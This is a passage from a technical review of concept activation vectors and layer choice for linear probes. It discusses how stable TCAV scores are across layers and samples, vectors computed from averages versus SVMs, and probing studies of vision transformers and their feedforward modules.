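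He et al. found that their results depended heavily on the training objective. In the main experiment, they gave the variance of the scores three times the weight of the difference between the vectors. With equal weights, the standard deviation for "striped" in GoogLeNet was 0.172, barely below the 0.185 of separate vectors, and the mean score was 0.841 instead of 0.699. When they removed the terms that keep the vectors close to the originals, the scores were about 0.5 at every layer, so the layers agreed almost perfectly but the scores contained no information about the concept.

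Layers can disagree because of chance differences in the fitted vectors, because the vectors represent different things, or because the concept's effect differs between pictures and layers. Combining several noisy vectors is a reasonable way to reduce chance errors, but a penalty on disagreement applies whatever the cause, so it may also remove real differences like the one in the example with pictures A and B. A fairer test would apply the method to a network trained on Elements, where one could check whether the fused vector for "cross" gives the right answer.

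Combining layers offers some protection when the vector in one layer is badly wrong. He and colleagues altered pictures of dots so that their activations in one layer of GoogLeNet resembled those of stripes. The TCAV score of "dotted" for "zebra" in that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96 when each layer had its own vector, but only from 0.38 to 0.49 with the vector fused across layers.

TCAV scores can also agree across layers without any such training and still be uninformative. In the melanoma network, Nicolson and colleagues computed vectors for medical concepts such as irregular streaks, using random pictures as negative examples. The probes were only 50% to 65% accurate (guessing gives 50%), yet many TCAV scores were consistent across layers. Using pictures without the feature as negative examples raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%, but vectors for opposites, such as regular and irregular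 vascular structures, were then often the most similar to each other. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of scores could be interpreted.

### Computing the vector from averages

Aslam and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes from the classifier used to compute the vectors. Kim and colleagues' software normally uses a linear SVM. Aslam and colleagues instead take the average activations of pictures with the concept and subtract the average activations of pictures without it. The resulting vector points in the same direction as Diniz and Schwartz's w₁.

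The difference of averages and the classifier's vector can give opposite signs for a concept's effect on a class score. Suppose a concept adds 1 to activation a₁ and doesn't affect a₂, but both activations also contain the same random disturbance. The difference of averages is (1, 0). A good classifier uses a₁ − a₂, which cancels the disturbance, so its vector is (1, −1). If the class score is a₁ + 2a₂, the concept raises it by 1. Moving along (1, 0) also raises the score, but moving along (1, −1) lowers it. The classifier's vector therefore gives the wrong sign for the concept's effect, even though it is better for detecting the concept.

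Aslam and colleagues compared the methods by measuring how closely each layer's TCAV scores agreed with those of the last hidden layer. They calculated agreement as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the scores. They used three convolutional networks and four image datasets: CelebA, a dataset of skin lesions, a synthetic dataset of shapes, and ImageNet. The table shows the agreement for a ResNet-50. All columns except the last use the difference of averages.

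| Block | CelebA | Skin lesions | Synthetic shapes | ImageNet | ImageNet with SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth stage, last | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.955 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| Fourth stage, second | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.906 | 0.662 | 0.932 |
| Fourth stage, first | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.804 | 0.631 | 0.795 |
| Third stage, last | 1.000 | 0.903 | 0.783 | 0.352 | 0.540 |
| Third stage, fifth | 1.000 | 0.885 | 0.650 | 0.244 | 0.443 |

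Researchers conclude that layers near the end mostly agree with the last hidden layer, and they suggest using the last hidden layer in place of the five layers before it. This saves time because the gradient there is constant, so one needs to compute only a dot product.

The first row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Only average pooling separates the last block from the last hidden layer, and averaging the pooled activations gives the same result as pooling the averaged activations. If both average-based vectors use the same pictures, they must therefore have the same S, whatever the network has learned. This isn't true of vectors from an SVM, so part of the advantage of using averages in this row is a mathematical consequence of the pooling.

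On ImageNet, the substitute fails for earlier layers. With the difference of averages, the scores at the last hidden layer should mostly be near 0 or 1, so a layer that always scored 0.5 would have an agreement of 0.5. Agreement in the third stage was only 0.244, so the scores there were usually the opposite of those at the last hidden layer. This test covered only "striped" and a few animal classes, but ImageNet is the only one of the four datasets with many classes.

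Agreement didn't always decline smoothly with distance. In DenseNet-121 on CelebA, it was 0.200 in the layer nearest the end and 0.999 in the layer before it. DenseNet joins each layer's output to those of earlier layers in the same block, so a vector for one layer's own output may cover only a small part of what the network passes on. Diniz and Schwartz found a similar problem inside the blocks of a ResNet.

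Vectors computed from averages can also include related properties more easily. For "necktie" and "not blond", they gave a TCAV score of 1.000 at all 15 layers tested in the three networks, with no variation between runs. But in CelebA, most people with neckties are men and most people with blond hair are women. The average difference between photographs with and without neckties therefore includes many signs of gender, and the stable score may partly measure those signs.

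Aslam and colleagues recommend the SVM for ImageNet because it gives higher agreement between layers. That reason is open to the same objection as GCAV, since agreement isn't evidence that the vectors are right.

### How many random pictures a vector needs

Some of the disagreement is due to chance, because each CAV depends on which random pictures the researchers drew. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, kept the concept pictures fixed, fitted the vectors by logistic regression, and calculated that under mild conditions the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N when N, the number of random pictures, is large. Ten times as many random pictures give a tenth of the variance, so the typical error shrinks to about a third.

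Their experiments with pictures, tables and text roughly matched this. In some of the image experiments, however, the variance rose at first and fell only after about 200 random pictures. Many studies use fewer. He and colleagues, for example, used 50. Adding random pictures also can't make up for poorly chosen concept pictures, such as a set in which all the stripes are on fabric.

TCAV scores benefit less from additional pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the scores soon levelled off, which they attribute to borderline pictures, where S is close to zero. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, describe the effect with a simple model. If S has the true value μ and an error with variance σ²/N, the probability that it comes out positive is

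Φ(√N μ / σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If μ is 0, the sign remains a coin toss however many pictures one uses. If μ is 0.01 and σ is 1, the probability of the correct sign is 54% with 100 pictures and still only 84% with 10,000.

The TCAV score is most sensitive to small changes in the concept vector where the gradient is the same for every picture. In an intermediate layer, S may be close to zero for some pictures but not for others. At the last hidden layer, S is the same for all pictures, so if it is close to zero, a small change in the vector can flip its sign for all of them and move the score from 0 to 1. This seems to have happened with the neckties in Inception v3.

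For a stable TCAV score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging many runs with a modest number of random pictures in each, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. They recommend using more random pictures in a single run when the goal is a stable vector, for example to remove a bias from a network.

Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting a fixed number of pictures between runs makes each vector less accurate and pulls the average score towards 0.5. Suppose 400 pictures give a 98% chance of the correct sign. With five runs of 80 pictures, the chance in each run is only 81%, so a concept that should score 1 would score about 0.81 on average.

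Instead, they use all the pictures for one vector and replace the yes-or-no count with a graded one. Each picture contributes Φ(κS/τ), where τ is the standard deviation of S due to the choice of pictures and κ controls how sharp the transition is. A clearly positive S contributes almost 1, and an S near zero contributes about 0.5. With κ = 1, the contribution can be read as the probability that the true S is positive, if the model is right and positive and negative values were equally likely beforehand. A smaller κ gives the same average score as several runs, with no more variance. The graded count makes the score more stable, but it doesn't show how large the concept's effect is, because S is measured relative to its own uncertainty.

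Vectors computed from averages also take much less computation, which makes it easier to follow the advice to use several layers. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) subtract the average activation of all the pictures from the average activation of the concept pictures. The resulting vector has the same direction as if they had subtracted the average of the random pictures, but a different length. On average, this was 46 times faster than fitting an SVM. They show that both methods find the same vector if the activations of each group are normally distributed with equal spread in all directions, and if all the training pictures help determine the SVM's boundary. The last condition is nearly met in layers with very many activations, but the condition on spread is strong, and the example with (1, 0) and (1, −1) does not meet it.

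Schnoor and colleagues tested their scores on bird attributes in a network based on ResNet-18, drawing new pictures 250 times for each setting. They compared the results with two reference vectors. The first came from all available reference pictures with and without the attribute, so it partly reflected which species have it. The second was the average of the differences between pictures with and without the attribute within each species. As the number of pictures rose from 40 to 400, the variance of the scores fell, but the error of some of the graded scores rose slightly when measured against the within-species reference. The additional pictures made the vectors more precise estimates of a direction, but that direction still partly represented the species.

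## 2022–2026: The best layer in vision transformers

Most of the networks discussed so far are convolutional, so their early layers respond only to small patches of the picture. In a vision transformer, every part of the picture can influence every other part from the start, so the earlier findings about depth may not carry over. Since 2022, several groups have looked for the vision transformer layer that works best with a linear probe, and at first they disagreed about whether it is the last one.

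### Inside a transformer block

A vision transformer first cuts the picture into square patches. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The network turns the pixel values of each patch into a list of numbers called a token and adds numbers that encode the patch's position. Many vision transformers also have an extra token, called CLS, which starts out the same for every picture and is updated with information from the patches layer by layer. The original vision transformer, ViT, computes its class scores from the CLS token alone.

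The tokens then pass through a series of blocks, 24 of them in the version called ViT-L. Each block adds something to every token twice:

1. *Attention* moves information between tokens. Each token i computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value, all of them weighted sums of its own numbers. The products qᵢ · kⱼ, after scaling and a softmax over all tokens j, determine how much token i takes from each token j. The block adds the resulting mixture of values, after one more linear step, to token i.
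2. A *feedforward network* processes each token x separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights and σ is usually a smooth variant of ReLU. W₁ typically makes the list four times as long, and W₂ shortens it again. The block adds the result to the token.

Because each step adds to the token instead of replacing it, information can pass through many blocks almost unchanged, as it can through the skip connections of a ResNet. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. Each block offers eight places to fit a probe:

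| Place | Contents | Numbers per token in ViT-L |
|---|---|---|
| LN1 | Residual stream, normalised for attention | 1,024 |
| MHA | Output of attention | 1,024 |
| RC1 | Residual stream after adding MHA | 1,024 |
| LN2 | Residual stream, normalised for the feedforward network | 1,024 |
| FC1 | W₁x | 4,096 |
| Act, the feedforward activation | σ(W₁x) | 4,096 |
| FC2 | W₂σ(W₁x) | 1,024 |
| RC2, the block output | Residual stream after adding FC2 | 1,024 |

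Most studies of depth have compared only the block outputs.

### Conflicting results

Head2Toe, a method from Evci and colleagues (2022), selects useful features from across a network instead of from a single layer, and fits one classifier to them. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, note that Head2Toe helped more when the new images were less like the network's training images. Earlier layers must therefore have contained information that a linear classifier could not get from the last layer.

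Three studies from 2025, which Odonnat and colleagues also summarise, compared single layers and reached different conclusions:

- Skean and colleagues found that intermediate layers were better in autoregressive vision models, which learn to predict a picture piece by piece. The last layer remained best in ViT and in DINOv2, a network that learns without labels by comparing different crops of the same picture.
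- Bolya and colleagues found the best layer before the end in contrastive models, which learn to tell matching pairs, such as a picture and its caption, from mismatched ones.
- Uselis and Oh found that intermediate layers could be better even in ViT, particularly on pictures unlike those used for training.

In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) suggest why Skean and colleagues saw no benefit from intermediate layers in ViT and DINOv2. Skean's team ran its vision experiments only on ImageNet, which was part of the networks' training data. The last layer may be best for images like those in the training data but not for others.

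### Familiar and unfamiliar pictures

Odonnat and colleagues took a ViT with 86 million weights, trained on the 21,000 classes of the full ImageNet, and fitted probes to its CLS token on 11 datasets. For flower species, probes on the block outputs stayed accurate up to the last block. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as "airplane" and "dog", probes on the last blocks were less accurate than those on earlier blocks when the pictures had speckle noise. After the researchers fine-tuned the network on each dataset, accuracy was highest at the end of the network.

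They conclude that the late layers do badly because the new pictures differ from the training pictures. The comparison between clean and noisy CIFAR-10 supports this, since the ten classes are the same and only the pictures differ. The fine-tuning result is weaker evidence for this because fine-tuning used the same labels that the probes then predicted, so we would expect high accuracy near the output even if the new pictures resembled the training pictures.

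Mercier and Santin (2026), in *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines*, found a similar early peak on CIFAR-10 using non-linear probes. They divided a ViT and the convolutional network VGG-19 into five parts each and usually got the best accuracy after removing the last one or two parts. The decline near the end is therefore not limited to transformers.

A possible reason is that the last layers of a classifier move all pictures of a class towards the same point, an effect called neural collapse. If every picture of a zebra produced the same activations, no probe could distinguish a front view from a side view. Researchers have mostly studied neural collapse in smaller networks trained for a single task, but face recognition networks similarly lose information about smiles.

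Odonnat and colleagues also compared the eight places within each block. The table shows the highest accuracy that four of these places reached in any block of the ViT.

| Dataset | LN2 | Feedforward activation | FC2 | Block output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower species | 96.6% | 91.6% | 95.2% | 96.6% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 89.5% | 83.5% | 85.8% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 85.3% | 90.0% | 92.1% |
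| CIFAR-10 with speckle noise | 60.0% | 63.4% | 58.0% | 59.8% |
| Sketches of objects | 33.1% | 34.9% | 28.5% | 33.0% |

The feedforward activation was best on seven of the 11 datasets, and all seven consisted of corrupted pictures, sketches or clip art. On flowers, pets and clean CIFAR-10, it was five to seven points worse than the block output. FC2 was worst on eight datasets, which makes sense because it contains only what the block adds to the residual stream.

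The network computes the feedforward activation from LN2's output, so by the data processing inequality the activation can't contain more information about the class than that output does. When a probe does better on the activation, W₁ and σ must have made the information easier for the probe to use, as the hidden layer did in the small network with two inputs.

### Fifteen networks, eight places in each block

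The later study by Odonnat and colleagues, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, covers 15 networks from four families. ViT learned from labels, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from unlabelled pictures. AIMv2 learned by generating patches of pictures and words of captions. The networks have 340 blocks in total, and the researchers tested eight places in each block on 18 datasets and 15 corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, making nearly 90,000 tests. This time they averaged the patch tokens and left out the CLS token.

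Their baseline is the output of the last block. They define the gain g(ℓ, m) as the accuracy at place m in block ℓ minus the accuracy of the baseline, and calculate three maximums for each network and dataset:

- G_layer is the largest gain from changing the block while still using the block output.
- G_module is the largest gain from changing the place while staying in the last block.
- G_joint is the largest gain from changing both.

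If the baseline is right 70% of the time, the best block output 72%, the best place in the last block 73%, and the best place anywhere 76%, then G_layer is 2 points, G_module is 3 and G_joint is 6. G_joint can never be smaller than the other two, but either of those could be larger than the other. In the experiments, G_module tended to exceed G_layer, so moving within the last block usually helped more than moving to an earlier block's output.

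The feedforward activation performed best in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of network and dataset, followed by LN2 in 9.3%. The block output was best in 5.9%. The best activation was in the last block more often than in any other, although the best block varied between datasets. Odonnat and colleagues therefore suggest the feedforward activation of the last block as a default. The table compares this default with the baseline in the 307-million-weight version of each family, averaged over the 18 datasets.

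| Network | Baseline accuracy | Gain from the feedforward activation of the last block | Gain from the best place anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 66.0% | 2.3 points | 4.4 points |
| DINOv2 | 78.0% | 1.3 points | 2.4 points |
| DINOv3 | 79.8% | 0.4 points | 1.7 points |
| AIMv2 | 79.4% | 0.7 points | 1.8 points |

On average over all 270 cases, the default captured 41.9% of the possible gain, the best block output 31.9%, and the feedforward activation of the best block 78.1%. Some individual gains were much larger than average. In the largest DINOv2, accuracy at recognising aircraft models was 72.2% at the baseline, 76.0% with the default and 82.2% at the best place.

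The default can also lower accuracy. In ViT-B, the smallest ViT, the average fell from 61.8% to 55.2%, even though earlier feedforward activations in the same network often outperformed the baseline. The average also fell in three of the four versions of DINOv3, including the largest.

The figures for the best place overstate what to expect on new images, because Odonnat and colleagues chose the place by its accuracy on the test images, which is why they call the gains "oracle" gains. ViT-L has 192 places, and the best of 192 scores will usually beat one fixed score a little even if all the places are equally good. One dataset has about 1,900 test images, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.9 points, and a gain of one point there means little. The ten-point gain on aircraft, with 3,333 test images, is far too large to explain this way.

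### Does the extra width explain it?

In ViT-L the feedforward activation has four times as many values as the block output, which could help a linear probe regardless of what the values represent. Odonnat and colleagues tested this by comparing the activation with FC1, which has the same width. In the last block of the four networks in the table, FC1 averaged 0.3 to 1.7 points below the baseline, so they conclude that width alone can't explain the activation's advantage.

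But FC1 is a poor control for width. The average of W₁x over all patches equals W₁ times the average of x, so the 4,096 averaged numbers at FC1 are weighted sums of the 1,024 averaged numbers at LN2. A linear probe on LN2 can therefore compute any score that a linear probe on FC1 can.

The function σ makes the extra width useful, because after it the numbers are no longer weighted sums of the same 1,024. Averaging over patches may increase this benefit, because the feedforward activation can preserve differences between patches that averaging would otherwise remove. Suppose one number at FC1 is 1 in half the patches of picture A and −1 in the other half, but 0 in every patch of picture B. Its average is 0 for both pictures, so a probe can't use it to tell them apart. If σ is ReLU, the values in picture A become 1 and 0, which average 0.5, while the average for picture B is still 0.

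Applying W₁ and σ would help the probe to some extent even if W₁ were random. Alain and Bengio found that random filters followed by ReLU made handwritten digits easier to classify, so some of the feedforward activation's advantage over the block output may not come from what the network learned. A stricter control would replace W₁ with random weights of the same size, apply σ and fit the probe again. Another would fit the probe to a random quarter of the feedforward activation, which has the same width as the block output. Evci and colleagues found that width couldn't fully explain the gains from Head2Toe, but Head2Toe combines features from many layers.

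In the earlier study, the best LN2 probe was right 48.4% of the time on clip art and the best FC1 probe 45.7%. In any block, the two places allow practically the same set of linear probes, so most of this gap probably comes from how the fitting procedure handles differently scaled numbers. Differences of two or three points between other places could have the same cause.

### Difficult datasets

Odonnat and colleagues measured each dataset's difficulty by the baseline's average error across all 15 networks. The possible gain increased with difficulty (rank correlation 0.87). They interpret difficulty as a sign that the new pictures differ from the training pictures, so the choice of place in the network should matter most for unfamiliar pictures.

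Part of this correlation comes from measuring the gain in percentage points. When the baseline is right 99.7% of the time, as DINOv3 was on flowers, no other place in the network can improve on it by more than 0.3 points. The pattern changes if the gain is measured as the share of the baseline's errors that disappear at the best place. In the four networks of matched size, this share was 32% to 54% for satellite pictures, one of the easiest datasets. It was 7% to 21% for Quickdraw, a collection of rough line drawings, and only 3% to 6% for microscope pictures of cells, the hardest dataset. The choice of place can therefore matter a great deal for easy tasks too.

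The experiment with corrupted pictures is better evidence for their interpretation. The researchers fitted probes to clean CIFAR-10 pictures and tested them on versions with five kinds of corruption, such as snow and motion blur, at three levels of severity. As the corruption became more severe, the possible gain grew and the best block moved earlier, even though the objects and the probes' training pictures stayed the same.

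People often compute concept vectors from clear web photographs and then apply them to other pictures, such as medical scans or security camera frames. The block that gives the best results on held-out web photographs may be too late in the network for these other pictures, so the held-out pictures used to choose the block should resemble the ones the vector will be applied to.

The possible gain was smaller in families trained on more data. Using the best place removed 15.7% of the baseline's errors in ViT, which had the least training data, 12.1% in DINOv2, 10.8% in AIMv2 and 7.6% in DINOv3, which had the most. Four families would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, and the families also differ in training method and design, so Odonnat and colleagues treat this only as an association. They found no significant effect of network size within families.

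### Textures

Most of the 18 datasets have classes such as "beagle", a model of aircraft or a type of land use. The Describable Textures Dataset, whose 47 classes include "striped" and "dotted", is the closest to the concepts in earlier studies. On this dataset, the feedforward activation of the last block did worse than the baseline in 11 of the 15 networks, better in three and equally well in one. In the largest DINOv3, its accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 84.9% for the baseline.

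In every network, another place did better than the baseline by 0.1 to 3.0 points, although gains this small could partly result from picking the best of many places. The default that works for most datasets is therefore a bad choice for textures. A probe for a single texture may also behave differently from one that has to choose among 47 textures.

### Places that the network may not use

None of these results shows that a network uses the information at the place where a probe reads it best. In ViT-L, the feedforward activation affects the rest of the network only through W₂, which turns its 4,096 numbers into 1,024. The activation can therefore change in at least 3,072 independent directions without changing anything later. A probe can use these directions, so a concept vector from this place may point largely along directions that have no effect on the rest of the network. The block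 output has no such bottleneck after it.

The problem is more severe in the last block of ViT. The class scores depend only on the CLS token, which the patch tokens can no longer influence after the last attention step. Changing the patches' feedforward activations there has no effect on any class score, so S, the rate of change that TCAV uses, is zero for every picture and every concept. In ViT, the default location, with averaged patches, can be good for detecting a class, but it can't be used to test what the classifier relies on.

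This may also help explain why ViT had the largest possible gain. Its training did not directly require the patch tokens in the last block to stay informative, so their average may be an unusually weak baseline.

DINOv2, DINOv3 and the vision part of AIMv2 do not produce class scores, so researchers must attach a classifier before they can test whether a concept affects an answer. The result depends on which tokens that classifier receives.

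### Labelled concepts in single patches

In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied named concepts instead of dataset classes. They mainly tested Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a Meta model that accepts pictures and text, on datasets where people had labelled the parts of each picture that show a concept. They scored each token z by its dot product with the concept vector v, then compared the scores of tokens inside the labelled regions with those of tokens from pictures without the concept.

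The scores overlapped heavily. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the dog's patches scored high for "animal" but also fairly high for "person". On OpenSurfaces, a dataset of labelled surfaces, the researchers measured the share of tokens inside the labelled regions that scored higher than 98% of the unrelated tokens. This share grew with depth and levelled off in the middle layers, but its peak averaged only about 40%. However, most pictures that contained the concept had at least one such token.

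Goldberg and colleagues call the highest-scoring tokens SuperActivators, and suggest that attention produces them. They consider an attention head (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in a block) that both reads and writes along v. If sᵢ is the score of token i, the head changes it to

sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ,

where αᵢⱼ is the softmax of γsᵢsⱼ over all tokens j, and λ and γ are positive constants. Take ten tokens, eight with a score of 0, one with 1 and one with 2, and let λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. After one step, the scores are 0.30, 1.57 and 2.97. The gap between the top two has grown from 1 to 1.39, while the gap between the middle token and the rest has grown only to 1.27, so the strongest token pulls away fastest.

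If the same head acts many times, attention eventually concentrates on the most extreme tokens, and the relative differences among high scores disappear. This is one reason separation might not keep improving with depth. The researchers found heads with some alignment of this kind for every concept and model they studied, and removing them reduced the gaps more than removing random heads. This shows that the heads affect the concept scores, but not that the model's answers depend on them.

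### How pooling changes the result

Goldberg and colleagues compared several ways to combine the scores of a picture's tokens into one score for deciding whether the picture contains a concept. They measured success by F1, which is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. For each method and concept, they chose the layer and threshold that gave the highest F1 on validation pictures, then tested that choice on other pictures.

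| Score used for the picture | COCO | Pascal | OpenSurfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring token | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Average of the tokens | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| CLS token | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| A random token | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, using the highest score instead of the average raised F1 by 0.16. Each method used its own best layer, so a poor choice of layer can't explain the difference.

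The average can miss a concept that appears in only a few patches. Suppose a picture has 256 patches whose scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and eyeglasses raise the score by 5 in four of them. The average rises by only 0.08, which is little more than its standard deviation of 0.06, while the highest score rises from about 2.8 to about 6. The average works better for a concept that covers the whole picture faintly, such as a brown tint. If the tint raises every score by 0.5, the average rises by eight standard deviations, but the highest score barely stands out.

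Pooling can also change which layer looks best. The CLS token is the same for every image when it enters the first block, so a probe on it there can do no better than chance, whatever information the patches contain. Comparisons that use the CLS token therefore put the earliest layers at a disadvantage. If the patches are averaged, a concept that covers a small part of the image may become readable only after attention has spread information about it to other patches. It may be readable earlier if the highest-scoring patch is used, because only a few patches need to represent it clearly.

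The first of the two studies by Odonnat and colleagues used the CLS token and the second averaged the patches, so their results for the same kind of ViT are not directly comparable. Neither method resembles a search for the strongest patch, so neither study shows which layer to use when computing a vector for eyeglasses that will be applied patch by patch.

### Why percentages of depth don't transfer

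Researchers often report the best layer as a percentage of a network's depth, but the same percentage can mean very different things in different networks. In the numbering that Odonnat and colleagues use, 80% is the ninth of 12 blocks in ViT-B and the 32nd of 40 in the largest DINOv2, so patches have exchanged information nine times by that point in ViT-B and 32 times in DINOv2. Halfway through AlexNet, an activation still depends on only part of the picture, whereas a patch token in a transformer can depend on all of it after one block.

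Where a network ends also depends partly on how one defines the network. AIMv2's vision encoder was trained with a decoder that generated image patches and text, and users normally discard the decoder afterwards. The block at "100%" was therefore in the middle of the network that was trained. In a model such as Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, the percentage likewise depends on whether one counts the part that processes images, the part that processes language, or both.

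The best depth differs between types of model even when the same researchers use similar methods. Odonnat and colleagues found the best results 50% to 70% of the way through nine language models, usually at LN2, but most often in the last block of the vision models.

Expressing depth as a percentage also leaves out the position within the block. In the last block of ViT-B, average accuracy differs by 6.6 points between the feedforward activation and the block output, although both are at 100% depth.
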